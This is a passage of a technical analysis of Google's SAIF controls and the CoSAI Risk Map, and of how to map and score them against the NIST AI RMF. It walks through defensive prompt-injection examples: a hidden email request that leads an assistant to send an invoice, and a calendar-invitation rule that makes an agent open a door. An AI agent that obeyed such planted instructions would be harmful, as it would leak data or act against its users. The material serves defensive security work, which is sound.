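Application Access Management controls who can use an application and how often. Limits on requests make it harder to overload or copy a model. Google's example of copying is Alpaca 7B, which Stanford researchers produced from 52,000 instruction-following examples. If a service allowed 1,000 questions a day per account, one account would need 52 days to collect that many answers, but 50 accounts would need just over a day. The limit is therefore of little use unless the organisation also makes it hard to open many accounts.

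User Transparency and Controls involves informing users of an application's risks and giving them choices over their data. The remaining three application controls are for agents.

### Assurance and governance controls

Red Teaming is broader than adversarial testing of a model. Curry and Beanish suggest goals such as stealing a particular model or poisoning a dataset, which might involve breaking into a storage system without sending the model a single prompt. Vulnerability Management is the continual testing of live systems, for instance to catch an update that reopens an old hole. Threat Detection raises alerts about attacks, and Incident Response Management deals with them. (The paper's summary table gives both the same description, apparently by mistake, so an analyst should copy the longer definitions instead.)

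Google uses "assurance" more loosely than security evaluators do, applying it to both red teaming and incident response. Red teaming can provide evidence that controls work, but an incident response plan is itself a defence that needs testing.

Product Governance checks that each model or product meets the organisation's security and privacy requirements. Risk Governance tracks the risk that remains after the other controls are applied. The two education controls cover policies and training, one for users and the other for employees.

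Nearly all of these controls apply to every risk, so an analyst can learn little from them about where an organisation's gaps are. A company with a red team could claim to address all 15 risks, even if the team had only tried prompt injection. The analyst should ask which risks the team has tested and when.

### Prompt injection traced through the map

Google's map can be applied to the email assistant that reads a hidden request for an invoice. The risk is prompt injection, which originates in the model and which Google links to three controls.

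For input validation, the company would scan the email, including any text the employee can't see, before the assistant reads it. Scanning only what the employee types would miss the attack. For adversarial training and testing, the supplier would train the model to ignore hidden requests, and the company would test the assistant with hidden requests of its own. For output validation, a program would check each outgoing message and hold any that would send an invoice to an unfamiliar address.

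If the input filter stopped 90% of these emails and the output check stopped 80% of the rest, 2% would still succeed. An attacker who sent 100 of them could expect about two invoices. This assumes that emails that pass the filter are no more likely than others to pass the output check, but a skilled attacker would try to write emails that pass both.

An analyst who stopped there would miss the agent controls, which limit the damage from a successful injection. The map links those controls to two risks, rogue actions, which covers the unwanted sending, and sensitive data disclosure, which covers the leaked invoice.

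### The agent controls and the principles behind them

Agents give attackers more parts to exploit than chatbots do. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes a reasoning core, which plans actions, and the tools, memory and documents that the agent uses. For example, an attacker could hide a rule in a calendar invitation that makes an agent open its user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. The user would have little reason to connect the open door with the invitation.

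*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the key risks of agents. Its three principles, as Google Cloud summarises them, are well-defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The Agent User Control, Agent Permissions and Agent Observability controls broadly put these principles into practice.

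Agent Permissions restricts an agent to the tools and actions it needs. Google also recommends adjusting the permissions to each request. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant needs permission to read messages but not to send them, so the hidden request for an invoice would fail even if the model obeyed it. Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction, because an attacker might persuade the model to ignore a restriction in its instructions. Google has published a customer-support agent that follows this approach. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the agent is designed on the assumption that someone may have manipulated it, and safeguards outside the model verify its actions.

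The principle of limited powers is obvious, and the Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers threat modelling, mocked it for that. Requiring an agent's permissions to change with each request is a more demanding standard, and an analyst can test whether the agent meets it.

Agent User Control requires the user's approval before an agent changes the user's data or acts on their behalf. Its effectiveness depends on what the approval prompt shows. A prompt that reads "Send email?" would probably not stop the invoice from being sent, but one that shows the recipient and the attachment might. People who approve hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading the prompts.

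Agent Observability means keeping records of an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. The records help staff investigate an attack but don't prevent it. They can also contain private messages, so they add to the risk of disclosure unless the organisation restricts access to them and eventually deletes them. Google's separate *Agent Risk Self Assessment* includes questions on all three agent controls.

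An agent also needs an identity when it uses other software. Curry and Beanish consider the agent's own identity suitable if all its users have the same permissions. Otherwise, the agent should act with the identity of the current user. For a hospital's booking chatbot, this would work as follows:

1. The patient logs in to the hospital's app.
2. The app sends the agent an access token, a temporary digital pass that identifies the patient.
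3. The agent checks the token and passes it to the booking software.
4. The booking software opens only that patient's appointments.

A patient who tricked the chatbot still couldn't see anyone else's appointments. But this method can't stop an attacker from misusing permissions the user does have. An email assistant acting as an employee could still send any invoice the employee is allowed to send, so the company would also need narrower permissions or user approval.

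### What Google does and what its customers have to do

For each control, Curry and Beanish list Google's own contribution under "What we do" and optional measures for the customer under "What you should consider". Google and the customer sometimes share a single task, such as updating software. On Google's service for running software in containers, Google automatically updates the central management system and supplies updates for the machines that run the containers, but the customer has to install those updates or turn on automatic upgrades. On ordinary rented machines, the customer is entirely responsible for updating the operating system.

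The division between cloud provider and customer is different from the one between model creators and consumers. A bank that trains a fraud-detection model on Google's cloud is both Google's customer and a model creator. Google encrypts the bank's stored weights automatically, but the bank has to decide which employees can access them.

An entry under "What we do" does not always mean that Google has carried out part of the control for its customers. For Internal Policies and Education, the paper describes how Google trains its own employees, not a hospital's staff. For Output Validation and Sanitization, it includes Google's promise to cover certain copyright claims, which may save a customer money but doesn't block any output. For Product Governance, it reports an assessment of Google Cloud's AI against the AI RMF. A customer could use this as evidence about its supplier, but not about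 an application it has built itself.

Some important protections are also off by default. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems, does not normally log prompts and responses, except for some abuse monitoring. A customer that needs these records to investigate an attack must turn on logging beforehand.

The paper is a guide for Google's customers, and nearly all the products in it are Google's own. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describe the controls as technology-agnostic. The control definitions apply on any cloud, but the product recommendations and the built-in protections under "What we do" don't carry over as directly. An organisation on another cloud should work out what each recommended product does and look for an equivalent. In place of Model Armor, for example, it would need a filter that screens prompts and responses for injection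 attempts, malicious links and personal data. It should then check whether the filter is on by default and test it. Google's customers also need to test Model Armor, because the paper gives no figure for how many attacks it stops.

### What CoSAI has changed

The CoSAI Risk Map has grown since Google donated it. It now has 35 controls, compared with 24 in Curry and Beanish's paper, and these refer to 36 risks, compared with Google's 15. Google still has a say in the map's direction because, according to CoSAI, the coalition's governing board has co-chairs from Google and Cisco.

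Many of the additions concern agents. In October 2025, CoSAI replaced a single box for agents and plugins with separate components for reasoning, tools, memory, retrieved documents, and input and output handling. One new control, Agent Execution Bounds, limits how many steps an agent can take, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't run up an unlimited bill. Another, Agent Inventory Management, requires organisations to register each agent before giving it credentials.

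CoSAI has also filled a gap in Google's treatment of data poisoning. Google lists creators as the only group that can mitigate it. But if a hospital rents a model and lets its chatbot search a folder of patient leaflets, someone could change the chatbot's advice by altering a leaflet, without touching the model. CoSAI's new control for retrieval systems covers this kind of attack, and application developers share responsibility for that control.

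The coalition has replaced Google's two roles with a longer list. Its introduction to the map lists seven, but the controls use eight labels: model provider, data provider, platform provider, model serving, agentic provider, application developer, governance and end user. These separate companies that Google's scheme would group together, such as one that trains a model and one that hosts it. Some assignments are unconvincing, such as giving Vulnerability Management to governance and end users when an application's developers would normally have to do much of the testing.

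CoSAI automatically checks its data files for inconsistent links between risks and controls, which should prevent some of the disagreements in Google's documents. The introduction is partly out of date compared with the files, however, and one passage still describes the controls in terms of creators and consumers. CoSAI has archived the questionnaire based on those two roles and replaced it with a tool that shows the risks and controls for each role without giving a score. By November 2025, CoSAI (2025) had also added links to the AI RMF and other frameworks for 15 risks and eight controls.

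## How a mapping between frameworks is built and scored

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for building a mapping. The mapper states its purpose, chooses a relationship style, then compares items pair by pair and records how they relate. Scarfone and colleagues wrote the method for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects. They point out that many existing mappings only assert that two items are related, so users still have to read both documents to find out how.

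### Stating the purpose

The mapper should first write down who will use the mapping, why, what kinds of items it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. A hospital with a booking chatbot might write: "Our security staff need to know which of the 17 security-related AI RMF subcategories our evidence for SAIF controls supports. We map from SAIF to the AI RMF and record only strong, direct links."

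Comparing all 24 SAIF controls with all 72 subcategories would mean considering 1,728 pairs. The hospital has only 17 controls to consider, and these choices leave it with 289 pairs. Scarfone and colleagues also advise against recording weak links. Almost any two security measures are related in some way, and a mapping that included every faint connection would be too long to be useful.

The kinds of items being mapped matter because two documents can use similar words for different purposes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, argues that most mappings don't account enough for differences in the documents' legal status, whom they govern and what they count as a risk. For example, an article of the AI Act and an AI RMF outcome might both call for risk management, but only the article is binding. A company that treated them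 as equal could wrongly conclude that achieving the voluntary outcome satisfies the Act.

### Choosing a relationship style

NIST describes four styles:

- A **concept crosswalk** records only that two items are related. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of "crosswalk".)
- A **supportive** mapping records how one item helps to achieve another.
- A **set theory** mapping records how much two items have in common.
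- A **structural** mapping records which items are parts of others, such as the subcategories within each AI RMF category.

In the supportive style, the mapper can add whether the supporting item is an example of the other item, integral to it, or a precondition for it. Hiring outside testers is an example for MEASURE 2.7 because it is one way to evaluate security, and automated attacks would be another. Writing up the results is integral to MEASURE 2.7 because the text requires documentation. Listing prompt injection as a risk under Map is a precondition for MEASURE 2.7 because it comes before evaluating that risk.

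Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style for similar sets of items with few partial overlaps, such as two versions of one standard. The supportive style probably suits SAIF's controls and the AI RMF's outcomes better, because they are different kinds of items and most of their overlaps are partial. The largest published mapping of the AI RMF's subcategories to security controls still uses the set theory style.

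### The five relations and the three rationales

The table compares one invented statement, A, with five others. Statement A is "Test the chatbot for prompt injection before each release."

| Relation of A to B | Statement B | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | "Before releasing any version of the chatbot, check whether prompt injection works on it." | The wording differs but the requirement is the same |
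| Subset of | "Test the chatbot for prompt injection and data leaks before each release." | B contains all of A and adds data leaks |
| Superset of | "Test the chatbot for prompt injection before its first release." | A contains all of B and adds later releases |
| Intersects with | "Test the chatbot for prompt injection and data leaks before its first release." | Only A covers later releases, and only B covers data leaks |
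| No relationship | "Encrypt stored chat logs." | They have nothing in common |

An organisation that has done everything in B has also done A if A is equal to B or a subset of it. If A is a superset of B or intersects with it, doing B achieves only part of A. "Intersects with" gives the least information, because it doesn't show which part A and B share or how large it is. Software can convert the equal, subset and superset relations into the supportive style automatically, but an expert has to look at each intersection again.

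The mapper also records a rationale, which is the basis for the comparison:

- **Syntactic** compares the words. "Restrict access to model weights" and "Limit who can read a model's parameters" have hardly any words in common, so they would intersect at most.
- **Semantic** compares the meanings. The same two statements are equal if both documents use "parameters" to mean weights and "access" to mean reading.
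- **Functional** compares the results of carrying the statements out. "Remove patients' addresses from the training data" and "Block answers that contain patients' addresses" describe different actions, but both stop a chatbot from revealing addresses it would otherwise have learned. They intersect, because the first also protects the addresses if someone steals the model, and the second also catches addresses from the hospital's live records.

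The same pair of statements can therefore have two correct relations, each under a different rationale. A mapping that gives the relation without the rationale is ambiguous.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the mapper complete a representative sample and ask other experts to review it before mapping the rest, to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. They also suggest checking pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes uncovers links the mapper missed.

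### The Secure Controls Framework's mapping of the AI RMF

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (27 March 2026) maps the AI RMF to the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, using the functional rationale throughout. Each row gives an AI RMF item, an SCF control, their relationship and its strength from 1 to 10. According to the guidance in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, human experts do the mapping, and 1 means a nominal relationship, 5 a moderately strong one and 10 a strong one. In practice, a 10 is for items that are equal to an SCF control or a subset of one.

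Three rows show how to read the mapping, and why to read it critically.

GOVERN 1.6 intersects with AAT-02 at a strength of 5. Both call for an inventory of AI systems, but GOVERN 1.6 adds that the inventory should have resources in line with the organisation's risk priorities, and AAT-02 specifies that it should include third-party systems. To meet GOVERN 1.6, a company with a complete inventory would still have to show that somebody has time to maintain it. The row is reasonable, although a 5 seems low for two items with the same main purpose.

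One row maps MEASURE 2.7 to AAT-10.5 as equal, with a strength of 10. AAT-10.5 is a control for evaluating the security and resilience of AI that the organisation will deploy. MEASURE 2.7 also mentions documenting the results, and AAT-10.5 doesn't, so "equal" is slightly generous. A second row maps MEASURE 2.7 to SEA-01.2, a control for achieving resilience, as an intersection with a strength of 5. The lower score makes sense because making a system resilient is different from evaluating whether it is.

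The row that lists GOVERN 1.2 as a subset of SEA-01, with a strength of 10, is hard to defend. Under GOVERN 1.2, organisations build the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness and explainability, into their policies. SEA-01 covers recognised security, compliance and resilience practices in designing and building systems. If the row were right, a company with good security engineering would fully achieve GOVERN 1.2 even if it had never considered whether its AI was fair.

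The relation "equal" can also be checked for consistency, because two items that equal the same control must equal each other. The SCF mapping marks both MEASURE 2.2 and MEASURE 3.1 as equal to AAT-17, a control for identifying and tracking risks. AAT-17 fits MEASURE 3.1, but MEASURE 2.2 concerns evaluations that involve human subjects, including how the organisation protects them. An analyst who followed the mapping without checking it could accept a risk register as evidence that a company protects its human subjects.

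Of the 56 rows under Measure, 31 are intersections and 25 are equal. NIST recommends few intersections for the set theory style, but here they are the majority, so in most rows only the strength score indicates how much the items share. The guidance explains only scores of 1, 5 and 10, although these rows also use 3 and 8. The mapping is a useful index of SCF controls to read alongside each subcategory, but its scores are too loosely defined to use in calculations without checking.

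### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of one framework's items that another framework matches. The simplest way to calculate it is to count the matched items. A more careful calculation gives each item a weight for its importance and each match a strength from 0 (no match) to 1 (a full match):

coverage = sum of (weight × match strength) ÷ sum of weights

This describes two documents. To find out how an organisation is doing, an analyst also multiplies each match by an implementation score, from 0 if the organisation has done nothing to 1 if it has fully carried out the matching control:

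organisation's result = sum of (weight × match strength × implementation) ÷ sum of weights

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital compares a list of controls with four outcomes:

| Outcome | Weight | Match strength | Weight × match | Implementation | Weight × match × implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test security | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Keep an inventory | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
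| Recover from attacks | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Notify people affected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | | **5.4** | | **3.6** |

The coverage is 5.4 ÷ 8, or 67.5%, and the hospital's own result is 3.6 ÷ 8, or 45%. The hospital loses 32.5 percentage points because the list lacks suitable controls, and another 22.5 because it hasn't finished carrying out the controls on the list. Reporting both figures is helpful because the first problem calls for new controls and the second for more work on existing ones.

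The coverage score also depends on the weights. If all four outcomes counted equally, it would fall from 67.5% to 57.5% with the same controls.

Multiplying by implementation also assumes that a half-finished control delivers half of its contribution to the outcome. But if the hospital has carried out only the half that has nothing to do with the outcome, the control contributes nothing.

Several controls can match the same outcome, and adding their strengths may count the same work twice. The SCF mapping links GOVERN 1.6 to four controls, each with a strength of 5. Dividing the scores by ten and taking the highest gives a coverage of 0.5, while adding them and capping the total at full coverage gives 1. An analyst would have to read the four controls to tell which is closer. Dividing by ten is also questionable, because the SCF defines 5 as "moderately strong", not as half.

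### How expert weights produce a percentage

*CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, from the free security design library Open Security Architecture, presents a larger calculation of this kind. It estimates how well NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue addresses the 243 controls in the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), which comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The estimated average coverage is 74.4%.

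Each of the 243 scores is a judgement, although the decimal place suggests a measurement. Lethaby describes them as informed professional assessments in *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks*. A score of 70% means that SP 800-53 covers most of a requirement's intent but has identifiable gaps. Another assessor could reasonably score the same coverage at 60% or 80%.

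The published breakdown puts 37 controls in the "full" band (85–100%), 161 in "substantial" (65–84%), 43 in "partial" (40–64%) and two in "weak" (1–39%). The average would be about 63% if every score were at the bottom of its band and about 83% if every score were at the top. Two experts could agree on the band for every control and still publish averages about 20 points apart. The choice of what to count matters even more, since only 15% of the controls have full coverage but 81% have at least substantial coverage.

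Some of the explanations also seem to belong to other controls. The entry for AIS-13, "AI Sandboxing", discusses red teaming, and the entry for AIS-15, on separating different kinds of prompts, discusses fairness and explainability. Similar mismatches occur from AIS-08 to AIS-15. The scores for those controls may therefore be based on requirements that the AICM places elsewhere or doesn't contain, and readers couldn't tell this from the average.

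The number is more useful as a comparison. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* uses the same kind of scoring and gives SP 800-53 an average of 84.5% against ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard. A general catalogue plausibly covers general security better than AI security. But an organisation can work out what to do next from the written gaps, not from either percentage.

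### Why coverage depends on direction

Suppose framework A has four items on chatbot security, and framework B has the same four plus six on fairness and staff training. If all the items have equal weight, B covers 4 of A's 4 items, or 100%, but A covers only 4 of B's 10, or 40%. A claim that two frameworks "overlap by 70%" is therefore incomplete unless the writer states which framework's total is the denominator.

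A more extreme example comes from TheArtOfService, a commercial compliance site that compares ISO/IEC 27001 with the security foundation OWASP's list of the main risks to applications built on large language models. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs ISO 27001:2022* reports 62% coverage, or 5 of 8 items. In the opposite direction, *ISO 27001:2022 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* reports 9%, or 9 of 95. The matches behind these percentages deserve some caution, since the first page reports no gaps in its headline figures but three in its text. Still, a seller could honestly quote either percentage for the same two documents, depending on the direction of the comparison.

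Strength scores also apply in only one direction. The SCF mapping makes GOVERN 1.1, on understanding and managing legal requirements for AI, a subset of CPL-01, which covers legal, regulatory and contractual requirements of every kind. It gives this relationship a strength of 10. A company that fully carries out CPL-01 should achieve GOVERN 1.1. The reverse mapping needs its own score, because a company that has dealt only with AI law has done a small part of CPL-01.

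### Why mappings do not chain

If item A intersects with item B, and B intersects with item C, it is tempting to conclude that A and C are related. Three invented controls show that they need not be:

- A: "Test the chatbot for prompt injection and for biased answers."
- B: "Test the chatbot for prompt injection and encrypt stored chats."
- C: "Encrypt stored chats and delete them after 30 days."

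A and B share the prompt injection tests, and B and C share the encryption, but A and C share nothing. A hospital would therefore be wrong to count its bias tests as evidence that it deletes old chats, even though the links from A to B and from B to C are both correct.

Many mappings go through a third catalogue, or hub. By its own count, the Secure Controls Framework maps more than 262 laws, regulations and frameworks to its own controls. Comparing 262 documents directly with one another would take 34,191 separate mappings, whereas a hub needs only 262. However, a link from one document to another through the hub is a guess.

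Two items can both map to the same broad hub control with high strength scores and still not overlap. GOVERN 1.1, which covers laws on AI, is a subset of CPL-01 with a strength of 10. A rule that a shop must keep to its contract with a payment card company would also be a subset of CPL-01 and could also earn a 10, but it has nothing to do with laws on AI.

Two items are certain to overlap only if the hub's control lies entirely within at least one of them and overlaps the other. Hubs tend to have broad controls, so this condition often fails. An "equal" relation satisfies the condition only if the mapper used "equal" strictly, which the SCF did not do for MEASURE 2.2.

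Two studies from 2026 give practical reasons for the same caution. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes software that matches known security flaws to the techniques attackers use. Its developers evaluated links made by experts and links derived through a chain of catalogues, then trained the software only on the experts' links and kept the derived ones as a weak signal.

In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) used a language model to sort AICM controls by their role in managing risk, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. For 11 of the controls, Voicu could also derive the role through the CIS Controls, a general security checklist. The two methods agreed on only seven. Someone would have to read the other four controls to find out which method was wrong.

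An analyst can still use a hub to find pairs worth reading. The finished mapping should mark which links came through the hub, and only links that someone has checked directly should count towards coverage.

### How far human mappers agree

If two competent people would map the same frameworks differently, coverage depends partly on who did the mapping. In the invented hospital example, a second mapper might score the match for security testing at 0.5 instead of 0.8, which would lower coverage from 67.5% to about 56%.

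The percentage of pairs on which two mappers agree can be misleading, because most pairs of items are unrelated. If each mapper marked 90% of pairs as unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs even if they chose at random. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If these two mappers agreed on 90% of pairs, kappa would be only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

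Some published mappings have no such measurement. In *AppSec Core* (2026), a model of software security mapped to several frameworks, one curator both made and reviewed the mappings. The links were far more consistent than those in 1,000 random shuffles, but one person can be consistently wrong. *AppSec Core* names an independent review with a measure of agreement as the most important next step.

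The closest evidence on agreement comes from related tasks. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, asked three AI safety researchers to compare a British research agenda with two American policy documents. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of documents from 0 to 5 on 15 topics. In 22 of the 30 comparisons, the standard deviation of their scores was 1 or less. On security, all three gave the first pair a 3, but they gave the second pair 0, 2 and 3. They worked from the same summaries, written by a language model, which probably made their scores more alike than if each had read the documents alone.

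In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of life-science rules as agreeing, diverging or silent, meaning one of the documents did not address the point. Kappa was 0.85 overall, and 0.98 for spotting silence but only about 0.8 for telling agreement from divergence. People mapping AI frameworks may find the same, since it is usually easier to see that a document omits a subject than to decide whether two passages are equivalent or merely overlap.

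Judging whether an organisation complies seems harder still. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed compliance with the EU AI Act from written descriptions of AI systems. Their agreement on a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions. Excluding two experts, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient, raised it to 0.786.

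None of these studies measured agreement on a mapping between the AI RMF and SAIF. An organisation can measure agreement on its own mapping by having two people independently map the same 20 to 30 items, chosen to cover all the main categories. The disagreements are often more useful than the agreement score because they show which items need a clearer rationale.

### Mappings drafted by language models

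A language model can draft a complete mapping in minutes and give a plausible reason for every row, but determining whether those reasons are correct is harder.

Voicu tested a model on 20 AICM controls. The model agreed closely with a human expert (kappa 0.847) and never invented a category. But when Voicu gave it eight pairs of control descriptions that used similar words for different purposes, one assessing a threat and the other resisting it, the model told only three pairs apart. When Voicu reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the model kept its answer only 79% of the time.

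The failure on similar wording is especially relevant to the AI RMF because MEASURE 2.7 is about evaluating security, while most SAIF controls are defences. A model that fails to distinguish assessing threats from resisting them could match a prompt injection filter to MEASURE 2.7 and rate it as full coverage. But the test was small and had only one human expert, so it can't show whether a second expert would have done better.

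Semitsu and colleagues had five language models score the same comparisons as their three researchers. On a scale of 0 to 5, the models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average. The size of the difference depended more on the model than on the researcher. The models had no detailed scoring guide or worked examples, and none of them was among the strongest available by late 2026, so better results are probably possible. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using models to write drafts for people to review, and combining several models instead of relying on one.

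Software can catch some errors before a person sees the draft. In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model proposes links between standards, and a separate program with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. The program checks that both items exist, that the type of relation is allowed, and that the link is consistent with references NIST has already published. These checks should stop invented subcategory numbers. They can't show that the existing references are right, and they help little when NIST has published no references for a pair of frameworks.

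A security team can sensibly let a model propose candidate links and quote the wording behind each one. A person should then read both items and decide on the relation. Rows marked "equal" deserve the most careful reading, because an analyst who trusts them will not look for gaps between the two items.

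## Checking the published mapping between the two

Google describes how SAIF relates to the AI RMF only in general terms. CoSAI links individual controls in its Risk Map to AI RMF subcategories, but many of the links are wrong.

### What Google says about SAIF and other frameworks

In *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone discuss how SAIF maps to frameworks such as the AI RMF. They advise readers to "think of SAIF as an umbrella framework" whose six elements can map to other frameworks. Their example uses guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre rather than the AI RMF. They list four items from the guidelines, including securing the supply chain and managing technical debt, and then SAIF's six elements, but they don't say which element matches which item.

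An analyst can supply some pairs for the AI RMF. Under SAIF's sixth element, Chuvakin and Stone recommend matching each use of AI to the organisation's risk tolerance. To do this properly, an organisation must first have decided its tolerance, as MAP 1.5 requires. But MAP 1.5 also requires it to document that tolerance, and a manager could approve a chatbot as "low risk" without any written limit. The sixth element therefore depends on MAP 1.5 but doesn't ensure that an organisation meets it.

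The AI RMF covers subjects such as fairness and interpretability. Google calls SAIF "just one part of a holistic approach" to responsible AI and refers readers to its other practices for those subjects. The word "umbrella" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the AI RMF fits underneath SAIF.

Google also claims, more modestly, that SAIF could help an organisation meet the AI RMF. Neither claim shows that any particular control achieves any given subcategory. Google has a commercial interest in how well SAIF fits the AI RMF, since it sells security products built around SAIF.

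### What CoSAI mapped

CoSAI keeps its Risk Map in secure-ai-tooling, one of its public GitHub repositories. In a method document dated 5 November 2025, CoSAI (2025) explains how a working group linked Google's 15 risks and eight of the map's controls to outside frameworks. Besides the AI RMF, the group used OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) and STRIDE (Microsoft's scheme for classifying security threats). The group compared the descriptions of the risks and controls with the concepts in each framework, then checked the links against published research and the frameworks' documentation.

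The map links only controls to the AI RMF. CoSAI's *Frameworks*, which lists the frameworks the map supports, allows ATLAS and OWASP codes for both risks and controls but AI RMF codes only for controls. The working group's reason was that the AI RMF is "control-oriented", which made risks difficult to map. That description is questionable because the framework is made up of outcomes.

Leaving out the risks also loses some of the most useful links. MEASURE 2.7 covers only what an organisation has recorded under Map. If a hospital went through SAIF's 15 risks during Map and recorded the ones that apply to its chatbot, its evaluation would have to include them. Analysts could see this if the mapping linked the risks to Map.

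The links to OWASP are easier to make because SAIF and OWASP both list risks, so the working group could pair SAIF's prompt injection with the OWASP item of the same name. Linking to the AI RMF is harder because it means pairing controls with outcomes. The AI RMF links are also given only as codes, without the type, strength or direction of each relation. The method document adds a short reason for four controls that it presents as key examples.

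### The four key rows

The codes need correcting before anyone can look them up. CoSAI's key defines "MS" as Manage and "M" as Measure, whereas NIST uses MS for Measure and MG for Manage. The codes in the four rows (MS-2.3, MS-2.6, MS-2.7, MS-2.8 and MS-2.11) must refer to Measure, because NIST's second category of Manage ends at 2.4. Under CoSAI's key, only MS-2.3 would exist, as MANAGE 2.3, which is about responding to previously unknown risks. A reader who looked it up there might not notice the mistake.

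The table compares the four rows with the wording in NIST's Core and suggests better matches.

| Control | CoSAI's link | What the subcategory covers | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Data Sanitization | MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluating security and resilience | MANAGE 1.3, keeping MEASURE 2.7 for tests of the cleaning |
| Training Data Sanitization | MEASURE 2.8 | Examining risks to do with transparency and accountability | MEASURE 2.10, for checks that personal data is gone |
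| Model and Data Integrity Management | MEASURE 2.3 | Measuring performance or assurance criteria in realistic conditions | MAP 4.2 and MANAGE 1.3 |
| Adversarial Training and Testing | MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluating safety | MEASURE 2.7, adding MEASURE 2.6 if an attack could endanger people |
| Application Access Management | GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on risks from third parties | MANAGE 1.3 |
| Application Access Management | MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluating fairness and bias | MEASURE 2.7, for tests of logins and request limits |

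MANAGE 1.3 appears three times because most of these controls are defences. It covers developing, planning and documenting responses to high-priority risks, and NIST lists mitigation as one of those responses. Tests of whether a defence works belong under MEASURE 2.7. Because MANAGE 1.3 applies to every kind of risk, from theft to unfairness, readers learn little about what a control does from a link to it. CoSAI similarly says that the AI RMF's codes are not specific enough for technical controls.

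**Training Data Sanitization.** The link to MEASURE 2.7 is right about the subject, since NIST lists data poisoning as a common security concern. But a mail provider that deletes suspicious user reports before retraining its spam filter has defended the filter without doing the evaluation that MEASURE 2.7 calls for. To produce that evidence, the provider could plant 200 false reports and record how many the sanitization removes.

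CoSAI's reason for this row, "data quality and provenance management", also explains the link to MEASURE 2.8. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes tracking the origin of training data as one way to support transparency and accountability. However, this control removes bad records and doesn't require anyone to trace where the rest came from. Google's Training Data Management control is closer to tracking origins. Sanitization includes removing sensitive data, so checking a dataset for remaining patient names would provide useful evidence on privacy under MEASURE 2.10.

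**Model and Data Integrity Management.** MEASURE 2.3 is mainly about how well a system works in conditions like those it will face in use. In the Playbook, NIST suggests measures such as false positive rates and prediction time. An integrity check shows only that nobody has altered a file, so a bank's fraud-detection model could pass it every day and still miss half the fraud.

The phrase "assurance criteria" in MEASURE 2.3 partly supports the link, but the Playbook's example of such a criterion is the competency and experience of the people involved. MAP 4.2 is a better match if the bank identifies and documents the integrity check as a control for its model. If the model came from a supplier, MANAGE 3.1 also applies, because it calls for organisations to apply and document controls for third-party resources.

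The **Adversarial Training and Testing** row is the most defensible of the four. MEASURE 2.6 mentions robustness, and one of its actions in the Generative AI Profile, MS-2.6-007, is to evaluate how people could get around safety measures (reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*). But NIST uses "safe" to mean that a system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment. An email assistant that leaks a confidential invoice has failed at security, but probably not at safety in that sense. The Playbook recommends red teaming under MEASURE 2.7, so the link to 2.7 should come first. Both 2.6 and 2.7 would apply to the water company's pump system, because falsified sensor readings could cause a flood.

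The control also includes training a model to resist attacks. That half is a defence, so it belongs under MANAGE 1.3.

**Application Access Management.** This row is the worst. GOVERN 6.1 would be relevant to a policy on suppliers' accounts, but this control restricts who can use an application and how often, whether or not they are third parties. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and has no evident connection with access. A bank that trusted the link could file its login records as evidence of fairness and never test whether its lending model discriminates. The Playbook lists authentication and throttling among the countermeasures under MEASURE 2.7, so testing this control fits best there. It also recommends access controls under MEASURE 2.10, but for datasets that contain personal information, which Google covers in a separate control.

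### What CoSAI has changed since

The current Risk Map contains only one of the four rows, the link between integrity management and MEASURE 2.3. CoSAI appears to have removed the other three, since those controls now have links to other frameworks but none to the AI RMF. Anyone who copies the four rows from the method document will include three links that the current map doesn't contain.

CoSAI has also added links for new controls. Eight of the map's 35 controls now link to the AI RMF, with 15 links in total. The table sorts the links by whether the control and the subcategory cover the same subject.

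| Control | Shares a subject with | Also linked to, with a different subject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Inventory Management | GOVERN 1.6 | MAP 3.4 |
| Inter-Component Transport Security | MEASURE 2.7 | MAP 3.4 |
| Component Identity Provenance | MEASURE 2.7 | MAP 3.4 |
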